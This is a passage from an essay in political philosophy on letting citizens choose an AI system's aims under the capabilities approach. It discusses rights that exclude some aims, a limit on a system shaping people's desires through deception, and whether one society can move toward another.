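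*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) offers a model for letting people choose the aims, in which those affected by an AI project decide which capabilities it should expand. It rejects maximising total utility because that favours majorities, and gives the example of contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic. The apps were meant to improve public health but reduced privacy, and no one could calculate how to balance the two without first settling which freedoms people valued most. The same is true of the 40 units. Citizens could give any reason for their choice, including that friendship is a better use of an evening than slot machines.

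Nussbaum would object if a majority chose an aim that demeaned other citizens, such as promoting its own religion. Reviewing the aim after five years would not satisfy her, because the minority would have spent those years as outsiders. Firm rights would therefore have to exclude some aims from the start. They could still allow aims such as supporting choirs or shortening working hours, which the state can defend as good for most people without condemning anybody's way of life.

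The limit on shaping desires is the hardest part to define. It cannot forbid all influence, since teaching a girl to read changes what she wants. For adults, London and Heidari offer a usable distinction. They count controlling what a person knows so that he chooses what somebody else prefers as deception. The system could tell the man with the slot-machine games that a choir meets nearby on Thursdays, but it could not hide his other options or make his games fail so that he grew bored and went. Somebody has to decide which interests to encourage in children, and the compromise leaves this to parents, teachers and voters, who can argue about it openly. Without such a limit, the five-yearly review would be of little use, because the system could make people content with whatever it had done.

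The compromise does not guarantee that society A will become society B. A's citizens may spend all 40 units on faster phones and go on living at 20, which Arneson would still call unjust if they could have done better. But they could also let a few towns try B's schools and working hours, and see how people there lived before voting on the rest.
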